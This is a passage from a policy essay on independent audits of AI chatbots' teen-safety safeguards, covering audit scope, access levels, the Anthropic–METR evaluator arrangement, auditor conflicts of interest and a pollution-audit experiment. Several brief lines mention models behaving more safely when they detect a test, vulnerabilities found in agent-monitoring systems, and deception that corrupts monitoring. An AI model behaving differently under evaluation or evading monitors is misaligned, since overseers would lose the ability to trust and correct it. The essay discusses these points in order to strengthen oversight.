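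An auditor who measures only the delivery of approved alerts reports 95% (228 of 240), a pass. Under the criterion above, the result is 76% (228 of 300), a clear failure. Of all 1,000 teenagers in danger, 23% had parents who heard in time. All three figures are correct, and an operator that can choose the audit's scope will choose the one that produces 95%.

The first thing to look for in an audit result is therefore the denominator. If the report doesn't make clear what 95% is a percentage of, the figure is nearly worthless. The next thing to look for is what the audit excluded. Brundage and colleagues want every report to list what the auditor left out and why, for instance because it did not apply, because money ran out or because the company refused access. A reader can compare that list with the operator's advertising and with recent news about the product. If newspapers have spent a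 year reporting on sexual role-play and the audit covers only self-harm, the omission needs a good reason.

The wording of the criteria also shows whether the audit tests results or only procedures. A process that never works can still satisfy "the operator has established a process for alerts", so "an alert reaches the parent" is a better criterion. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope lets a company meet its commitments in form but not in substance. They think an auditor should be able to widen the inquiry along the way, because some problems emerge only during the work. An operator will reasonably want a cap on the cost, but a contract that forbids any widening is a bad sign.

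A small audit is fine if its label is accurate. The title "Delivery times of approved parental alerts, March 2028" would mislead nobody, but using the same audit to advertise a product as "independently audited for teen safety" would mislead people about what was checked.

### Updates

If an operator loosens a filter one month after its audit, 23 months could pass before the next independent audit on a two-year cycle like that of Adam's Law, unless the operator itself judges that the change increases the risk to children.

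Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes around a model that make an audit out of date, such as a new safety classifier, a relaxed threshold or a different rule for routing users between models. They say that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. As a remedy they propose that each certificate state the conditions it rests on, and lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of them changes. They concede that nobody has yet agreed how large a change should trigger this. For a chatbot with parental alerts, a workable rule might be:

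| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model, or a new interface such as voice | Repeat all tests of behavior before release |
| New country or language | Repeat the tests in that language; check the crisis numbers and whether reviewers can read the conversations |
| New hidden instructions, filter threshold or default setting | Repeat the tests for the harms that the setting affects |
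| Fewer reviewers, or a new contractor to employ them | Measure alert times again |
| A serious incident, or a cluster of similar complaints | Investigate, and reopen every criterion that the incident calls into question |
| New colors or a corrected typing error | Record the change |

A rule like this works only if the operator reports its changes, and sometimes the operator doesn't know about them. A company that rents the model for its companion app may find that the supplier has altered it. Kirgis and colleagues saw the behavior of one API endpoint reverse within two months. To catch unreported changes, an auditor can also send the same few hundred conversations through test accounts every day and reopen the audit if the results fall below a set level, whatever the cause.

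Continuous testing has its own weaknesses. The operator may learn to recognize the test conversations, so the auditor has to keep replacing them. Scores fluctuate, and people will soon lose patience with an auditor who reopens the audit at every dip. Daily automated tests also can't show that the reviewers are exhausted or that managers ignore their complaints. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency to the subject: examine management and safety culture in depth once or twice a year, conduct a review after each major release or incident, and automate checks of whatever changes fastest. That seems right for consumer products, where the automated part is fairly cheap.

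### Six kinds of access

| Access | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | What a customer gets when the operator doesn't know who is testing | How common a failure is, or what happens behind the screen |
| Special test accounts | Which filter reacted, how the product treats a user of any age, what happens with a safeguard off | Whether real customers get the same treatment |
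| Logs | Actual rates and delays across many users | Harm that the system never recorded |
| Internal documents | What the company knew, what it decided and why | Whether staff did what the documents describe |
| Staff interviews | How people make decisions in practice, and where they cut corners | Reliable numbers, or anything staff are afraid to say |
| The model itself | Abilities that the filters hide, and signs that the model behaves differently under test | Anything about age checks, reviewers or alerts |

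Special test accounts are convenient, but the operator knows which accounts they are. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments in which the company cannot watch or influence the tests, and a commitment from the company not to train its models on the tests. An auditor of a consumer product can take the simpler precaution of opening ordinary accounts under names the operator doesn't know, running some of the same conversations, and checking whether the results match.

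The main decision about logs is who draws the sample. An operator that selects 200 conversations for the auditor can pick ones that make the product look good, even without meaning to. The auditor should therefore write the query and watch it run.

Internal documents can show how much a public statement leaves out. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two, and that the company conceded in the private version that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate but didn't show how close the estimate was to two. A pass or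 fail verdict can hide the same kind of detail, so an audit should also report the measured number.

Documents describe how a safeguard is supposed to work, but somebody still has to test it. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, later did the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities in three weeks. One or two skilled people with inside access can evidently find such problems in less than a month.

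An auditor can have three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets the auditor send messages and read replies, gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access gives a full view. A table of timestamps is more useful than any of these for auditing parental alerts. Model access matters more for questions such as whether a model gives safer answers when it detects a test. A company that rents the model for its app may be unable to give auditors access to the model's inner workings.

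### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose an assurance scale that runs from AAL-1 to AAL-4. The last column of this table adapts the scale to the example of parental alerts. The other columns summarize their proposal, including cost estimates that they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What it can still miss | Equivalent for parental alerts |
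|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to several versions, some documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Read the alert policy, interview the manager, run some test accounts |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Trace a random sample of conversations, flagged and unflagged, from message to alert |
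| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access and authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Permanent access to alert records, with notice of every change to the flagging system |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several teams check records that the operator cannot secretly alter |

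At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and Brundage and colleagues admit that some professions would not call this an audit. At AAL-2 the auditor bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathered itself, and confirms that the system tested is the one the public uses. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI (the most advanced systems) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the two higher levels not yet feasible.

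The AAL scale was designed for whole companies that build frontier models, and it needs several changes before it fits a companion app. An auditor receives records of how the company allocates its computing power at AAL-2 and can look for secret training runs at AAL-3, but neither helps much in determining whether a chatbot flirts with a 15-year-old. A consumer auditor needs user conversations, age-estimate errors and reviewers' queues instead. AAL-1 also relies on the API, and API results may not hold in the chat window, so even the lowest consumer grade should require tests through the app itself.

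Surprise inspections, one part of the top level, are much easier for consumer products. Inspecting a data center is expensive and needs the company's consent, but anyone can open an account on a companion app and test it without warning. Unannounced tests should therefore be routine at every level of a consumer audit.

The cost of an audit looks manageable for the companies that Adam's Law covers first. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for an operator at the law's $500 million exemption threshold. The same audit would cost half the annual revenue of a startup with a popular app and $2 million in revenue. Small operators need a cheaper audit, probably one that tests a few criteria well.

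Adam's Law doesn't set a level of assurance, so an audit that barely reaches AAL-1 might satisfy it. The contract should therefore name the level, and the report should state it too.

### The arrangement between Anthropic and METR

The fullest recent example of deep access comes from Anthropic, a frontier developer. When Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, Anthropic committed to giving them employee-like access without waiting for its rivals. Under the commitment, reproduced in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators are to check that the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes (roughly, whether the systems pursue the aims their makers intend).

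Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The company said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything that bears on safety, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that METR's team has six members, who have company equipment and workspace. Сизов (2026) writes in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that they have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

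METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Сизов quotes Anthropic as saying that it can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged communications and model architecture. METR may comment publicly on the redactions, including whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

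Three weeks later METR published two documents from its work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. In duration and access, this was roughly an AAL-2 engagement, but it covered only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

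The ban on vetoes seems to have held. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low. But the published review also included a judgment that was awkward for the company, because the evaluators thought it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

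The redactions were much broader than the October announcement suggested. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other AI developers. Work had begun two months before the announcement, so older terms may still have applied. METR could at least publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list in a table which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says was open to several interpretations.

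In an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report but had no editorial control over the rest of it. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators had a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages omitted from the public version of Anthropic's February report. They tried to mark each conclusion that drew on non-public evidence, which is worth doing in any audit.

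Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, as Gyges objects, whereas the bank examiners to whom the company compares METR's team have the backing of the state. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat, EconoTimes reported. The November work was about the pace of AI research, so a parent can conclude nothing from it about how Claude treats a lonely teenager.

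A consumer operator could still borrow the best terms: office access, no veto and a public right to comment on redactions. It should also list the permitted redaction categories in the contract, because "any non-public information" is too broad for an audit written for parents. It should name an outsider to settle disputes about those categories.

### Secrets, security and privacy

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, sets out the leading developers' common position on outside scrutiny in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It holds that outside assessments complement internal safety work but don't replace it. They can confirm a developer's own tests, try different methods or supply missing expertise. In a consumer audit, confirming would mean rerunning the operator's under-18 tests, and trying different methods would mean writing new ones. Supplying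 expertise, such as lending a child psychiatrist to the design team, is useful but isn't an audit.

The Forum says that assessors should receive only the information they need, and only after showing that they can protect it. Developers choose when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them, based on what they expect to be most informative. The rule limiting information to what is necessary is fair if the auditor decides what is necessary, but an operator that makes that decision controls the audit's scope. The Forum's paper excludes regulatory compliance assessments, so an operator could not fairly cite it to restrict an audit that the law requires.

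The security argument has merit. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in March 2026. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterward. An auditor working for five competing operators would be an even more attractive target.

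Auditors can reduce this risk without giving up access. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved learn about unreleased models, which they discuss under code names. Brundage and colleagues suggest company laptops, work on the premises, penalties for leaks, and the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers. Members of these teams see secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues also describe secure computing environments in which neither side sees the other's confidential material, though tests so far have involved only small systems outside normal use. Adam's Law lets operators require auditors to read documents on site and take few notes.

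Commercial secrecy is a weaker argument for a chatbot's operator than for a frontier developer. Anthropic could plausibly say that disclosing its training data and computing plans would help a rival, but disclosing how long a chatbot takes to alert a parent after a teenager's message would not. Filter thresholds and hidden instructions are a harder case because publishing them would help people evade the safeguards. That risk justifies leaving them out of the public report, but not withholding them from the auditor.

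Privacy is the best reason for caution about what an auditor may see, especially in consumer products. The records an auditor most needs are teenagers' conversations about suicide, which the teenagers did not write for an auditor to read. The operator can remove names and contact details first, but a long conversation may still identify its author. Clinicians can read a sample on the operator's premises and take away only their ratings. Running invented conversations through test accounts can replace much of this reading, but not all, because only real conversations show what the system missed.

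If an operator still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards allow. For parental alerts, if an operator won't let anyone sample its unflagged conversations, the auditor would not credit it with catching the dangerous ones.

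## Incentives that weaken an auditor's independence

An auditor who has seen every record can still write a more favorable report than the evidence supports, though rarely because of a bribe. More often, the auditor has something to lose if the client is unhappy and repeatedly settles doubtful points in the client's favor without intending to mislead anyone.

### How the pressure works

Under Adam's Law, as in most private auditing, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. The parents who rely on the result cannot hire or fire anyone. Even imagining this relationship can affect a professional's judgment. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which auditors assessed ambiguous accounts. Those asked to imagine that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounting than those who imagined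 working for an outside party, even though nobody stood to gain money.

The hope of repeat work also pressures auditors to report favorably. Adam's Law requires an audit every two years, so a firm bidding for the first audit is also competing for later ones. Banning fees that depend on the result doesn't solve this. Brundage and colleagues point out that the auditor may still believe future work depends on a favorable report. The effect often appears in changes between the draft and the final report, such as replacing "failure" with "area for improvement". Some professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. AI auditors may find it hard to stay below those limits because there are few frontier companies to audit.

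A firm that audits a companion app could also earn far more from advising the same operator on its age checks than from the audit. A critical audit would then put both fees at risk, and at the next audit the firm would be judging its own advice. Readers can look for this conflict by comparing what the operator pays the firm for the audit with what it pays the firm for other work.

The prospect of a job with the audited company can also weaken an auditor's independence. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that people with the right skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would be auditing. An auditor who hopes for such an offer won't want to be known for delaying a launch. AB 1405 has no cooling-off period, so an auditor can join the company the day after the audit ends. It is a warning sign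 if several of an audit firm's former auditors now work for its clients.

An operator can get an easy audit by shopping for a lenient auditor, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose ten firms interpret the same vague criterion in good faith and would set pass marks ranging from 80% to 98%. The operator can interview all ten and hire the one that would set it at 80%. Outsiders usually see only what happens afterward, such as a change of auditor soon after a critical report.

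A non-profit auditor that charges nothing can still depend on the companies it audits for donations, free computing power or access to unreleased models. A company can withdraw any of these without breaking a contract or giving a reason.

A shared outlook is the hardest influence to detect, because disclosing fees doesn't reveal it and the auditor will sincerely deny it. An auditor who spends months in the operator's office learns its vocabulary, comes to like its staff and hears them justify every shortcut. Eventually the auditor sees a parental alert that arrives nine hours late as "a known issue with the queue" rather than a safety failure. Lilian Edwards warned of this "cultural capture".

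### What honesty can cost

Suppose a client brings an auditor $300,000 in profit a year and would normally stay for six more years, for a total of $1.8 million. The auditor finds a serious failure. Reporting it would raise the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, an expected loss of $900,000. A false pass would cost the auditor $5 million in damages, penalties and lost business, but only if somebody exposed it. Reporting the failure is therefore the better financial choice only if the chance of exposure is above 18% ($900,000 divided by $5 million).

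Small changes to these invented figures move the threshold a long way.

| Situation | Expected cost of honesty | Cost of an exposed false pass | Exposure must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | $900,000 | $5 million | 18% |
| A bad report raises the chance of losing the client by only 25 points | $450,000 | $5 million | 9% |
| The auditor also earns $200,000 a year in profit from consulting for the client | $1.5 million | $5 million | 30% |
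| The auditor is a small firm with only $1 million to lose | $900,000 | $1 million | 90% |

The partner who signs the report can have a stronger incentive to give a false pass than the firm does. Suppose the partner receives 10% of the profit from this client but would bear only 1% of the firm's loss after a scandal. An honest report would then cost the partner an expected $90,000, while exposure of a false pass would cost the partner $50,000. The partner would therefore make more money from a false pass even if exposure were certain.

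Delay also weakens the incentive to be honest, because an angry client can leave this year while exposure may take five years. At a 10% interest rate, the expected cost of honesty falls to about $650,000 in today's money, but a $5 million loss five years from now falls to $3.1 million. The chance of exposure needed to make honesty the more profitable choice therefore rises from 18% to 21%.

An auditor is also less likely to be caught giving a false pass on criteria that outsiders can't check. If it falsely reports that a chatbot's one-hour limit works, any parent can find out by timing a session. But the evidence of whether the system flags most suicidal messages is in the operator's logs, and under Adam's Law the full audit report stays with the operator.

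The calculation leaves out a lot. Many auditors would report the failure no matter how much money they would lose, because of professional ethics or because they couldn't live with hiding it. Reputation appears only as part of the $5 million, although it also affects an auditor's business before any scandal. A reputation for strictness attracts operators who need to convince a skeptical insurer and repels those who want an easy certificate. An auditor can also choose something between honesty and a false pass, such as mentioning the failure only on page 90 of the report. The calculation also assumes that the auditor makes a deliberate choice. The experiment with the ambiguous accounts suggests that much bias isn't deliberate, in which case bigger penalties may do little, since auditors who believe they are being fair don't expect to be caught.

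### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an energy-trading company, paid its auditor $52 million for the year 2000. The auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. About $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen's staff had permanent space in Enron's building, and Enron's chief accounting officer had previously worked at Andersen.

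Enron hid debts and inflated profits through partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. In November 2001 it corrected its accounts for 1997 to 2000, which removed nearly $600 million of reported profit and added $628 million to the debt reported for the end of 2000. It filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

Andersen had known about some of this. In its audit for 1997 it proposed corrections of $51 million. Enron declined to make them, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway, treating the amount as immaterial, although Enron's reported profit that year was only $105 million. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. The fees could reach $100 million a year, according to an email about the meeting. In March, after complaints from Enron, Andersen removed an internal expert from Enron matters who had objected to some of Enron's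 accounting.

As regulators began to investigate in the fall of 2001, Andersen staff destroyed large quantities of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. It had employed about 85,000 people worldwide. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then little of the firm remained.

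The fees, the accounting errors and the shredding are well established, but it is an inference that the fees caused the bad audits. The criminal case was about the shredding, and no court found that Andersen had approved false accounts to keep its income. Andersen said that Enron had withheld information about one of the most important partnerships. A committee of Enron's board concluded in 2002 that Andersen had failed in its professional duties, but the board had an interest in shifting some of the blame. Research on other companies is mixed. Of two well-known studies from 2002, one linked consulting fees to manipulated earnings, and the other found no link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail.

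Enron supplied well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had good reason to give up the client, but the lead partner on the account and the Houston office had much more at stake. A rule limiting a client's share of the whole firm's fees would not have addressed this problem.

### The credit rating agencies before 2008

A credit rating agency publishes an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, with AAA as the safest grade. Investors used to pay for these opinions, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

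The arrangement came under much more strain when banks began to pool thousands of home loans and sell slices of the pool. A few banks brought most of the business, and they could ask several agencies for a preliminary view, adjust the pool until the agency's model gave it a AAA rating, and take the deal elsewhere if an agency resisted. A U.S. Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that Moody's annual revenue from rating such securities had risen from about $61 million in 2002 to more than $260 million in 2006. S&P's figures were nearly the same.

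According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 financial crisis, Moody's rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA from 2000 to 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

The credit rating agencies' errors don't prove that fees corrupted their ratings. The agencies assumed in their models that house prices would not fall sharply across the whole country at once, and many people who earned no rating fees believed the same. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017 to settle claims by federal and state governments, and neither admitted breaking the law. But the Justice Department said S&P had acknowledged complaints by its own executives that it was avoiding downgrades for fear of losing business.

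Two academic studies come closer to isolating the incentive. Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 complex securities, many of them backed by mortgages, and found that a leading agency often gave more of a deal the AAA grade than its own model supported. The deals with the largest upward adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that between 1970 and 1974, when Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, Moody's gave higher ratings to the same bonds. Once S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match, mainly for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit. The second study is much better evidence than a scandal because the same two agencies were rating the same kind of bond and the main change was who paid.

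Arthur Andersen collapsed within a year over its work for one client, while Moody's and S&P misjudged thousands of securities and still dominate their market. These precedents differ so much that an auditor could use them to support almost any estimate of what it would lose if its failures were exposed.

### Who funds the AI evaluators

The first audits under Adam's Law have not happened yet, so the closest evidence on AI auditors comes from organizations that evaluate advanced models. These organizations are small, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialized non-profits and government institutes among them have a few hundred dedicated staff in total. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are so small that they could become financially dependent on the companies they test.

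METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, with a small contract from the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its policy on employee donations used to be looser. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an undated post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. METR still accepts significant amounts of free use of the companies' models.

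Neither rule covers investors. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. Eric Schmidt and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led. An auditor can therefore take no funding from AI companies and still receive money from their investors, though this doesn't show that either man has tried to influence METR.

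Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. It received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. Some professions treat 15% of revenue from one client as a threat to independence, and Anthropic's employees supplied more than twice that share.

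Some employees who donate to Transluce may want their employer to face tougher scrutiny. Miles Brundage gave Kahn this explanation for similar donations to AVERI, Brundage's own institute, which promotes AI audits but doesn't conduct them. But much of these employees' wealth is probably in company shares. If a harsh report hurt the share price, they would have less to give, and Transluce's managers would know this without being told.

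According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, generally asks for a fair market fee, refuses any fee that depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in its evaluation. Charging a fee at least makes the relationship clear, since a contract sets out the terms.

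But in January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a for-profit company with outside investors and a separate team selling tools to monitor AI agents. It is offering the tools first to companies at the frontier of building or using agents. Some of those customers could be developers whose models Apollo also evaluates, which would recreate Andersen's mix of auditing and other services on a small scale. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and have a mandate to put its mission first. That may help, but directors who meet a few times a year won't see how testers word their findings.

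Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, is unusually open about its finances. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million since 2022 from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, roughly 95% of the donations for which it states an amount. It also lists paid work or collaborations with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and says that Epoch invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. An accountant could not own shares in a company while auditing it. Epoch doesn't claim to be an auditor, but an operator that hired such an organization for a consumer audit would first need to settle whether it could hold such shares.

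Evaluators have tried to agree on common rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluators embedded in them. It also says that these evaluators should not do other significant business with the companies or accept payment that depends on their findings.

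*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the Forum's twelve member organizations share donors and staff with each other and with the industry. For example, one METR board member had been a founding advisor at Transluce, and the head of another member organization used to work at OpenAI. The sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), finds gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Its employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

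The gap on job offers seems the most serious, because an auditor can receive an offer during an evaluation without anyone else knowing. Shared staff are harder to avoid, because most people who understand how these companies work have worked at one. Brundage and colleagues think that excluding every expert who holds shares might leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and let others take part if they disclose what they own.

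*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some evaluators had been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and has put much of it into AI safety. The worry is partly the reverse of the Enron problem, since donors who fear a catastrophe may prefer evaluators who find danger. Donations from people with shares in AI companies could have the opposite effect, but the two biases won't necessarily cancel out. In consumer audits, the funding is more likely to skew the choice of subject than the findings, with plenty of work on rogue AI agents and little on whether a chatbot manipulates lonely teenagers.

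### Access as payment

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot with four AI companies, METR says that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. Any company could drop out silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

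METR sometimes left an unflattering claim out of its report when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. That is sensible if it applies the same rule to flattering claims. METR stands by its conclusions, and it had more editorial freedom than under some of its earlier agreements. Still, readers can't tell how much milder the report is than one by an evaluator with nothing to lose.

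Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that because AI companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Chan attributed evaluators' short testing periods and limited access to this dependence on the companies' goodwill. Some testers told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks to examine a model before release.

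Adam's Law somewhat strengthens an auditor's bargaining position, because an operator can't lawfully punish a critical auditor by withholding the documents the audit needs. The operator can still hire a different auditor for the next audit, however.

### Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute

The Youth AI Safety Institute lists three industry-related funders, without amounts: Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. A CNN report carried by KRDO put the institute's initial budget at $20 million a year, some of it from other foundations and wealthy individuals.

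OpenAI has other ties to the institute's parent, Common Sense Media. *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education* (THE Journal, 2024) reported a partnership between the two, and in January 2026 they jointly backed the ballot measure that preceded Adam's Law. The institute claims complete editorial independence, and Common Sense Media (2026) says that current employees and affiliates of funders or partners cannot sit on its board of advisors.

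In October 2026 the institute gave ChatGPT for Teens its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", and called on OpenAI to pause marketing it. Funding and partnership therefore did not guarantee OpenAI a mild result, but the rating doesn't rule out influence by funders. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that funders influence the institute's ratings and that they don't. Suppose also that the institute would give a product this bad the worst rating 90% of the time if it were uninfluenced and 30% of the time if it were influenced. These percentages are guesses, but under them the reader should become 75% confident that funders have no influence, up from 50%, which leaves a 25% chance that they do.

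Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* lists a "moderate risk" rating for Claude, made by the funder Anthropic, a "high risk" rating for Google's Gemini for schools, and an "unacceptable risk" rating for Grok. Neither Google nor xAI, which makes Grok, is on the institute's list of funders. But ChatGPT-5 was also rated "high risk", and Claude may simply be safer. With so few companies, nobody can separate the effect of funding from differences between the products. Funding could also affect which products the institute tests first, or how long it waits to publish, and a harsh rating of one product wouldn't reveal that.

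The institute also has an indirect tie to Anthropic. It works with Transluce, which got nearly a third of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees. A parent who checked only the institute's own list of funders would not learn this.

The institute can also resist pressure more easily than most auditors that an operator would hire. It lists eleven funders, and it tests ChatGPT through ordinary accounts, so OpenAI can't stop it by withholding access. An auditor with one large client and a desk in that client's office faces much more pressure, so the institute's willingness to criticize OpenAI is weak evidence of how that auditor would behave. Stronger evidence about the institute itself would come from its scores for Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on identical prompts, graded by people who didn't know which chatbot had answered.

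## Choosing and paying the auditor

Most of the pressures on an auditor come from who chooses it and who pays it. Companies nearly always choose and pay their own auditors, so there is little evidence on what happens when someone else does. The best evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

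### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private firm to audit them every year. The auditors visit three times, for about a day each, sample the wastewater and the boiler smoke, and report to the state's pollution regulator.

Each audit team needed four people with relevant degrees and had to renew its certificate from the regulator every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee, which averaged about 24,000 rupees ($480). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so evidently many auditors weren't taking all the samples. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could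 buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees.

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
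- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days later. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it.

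| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

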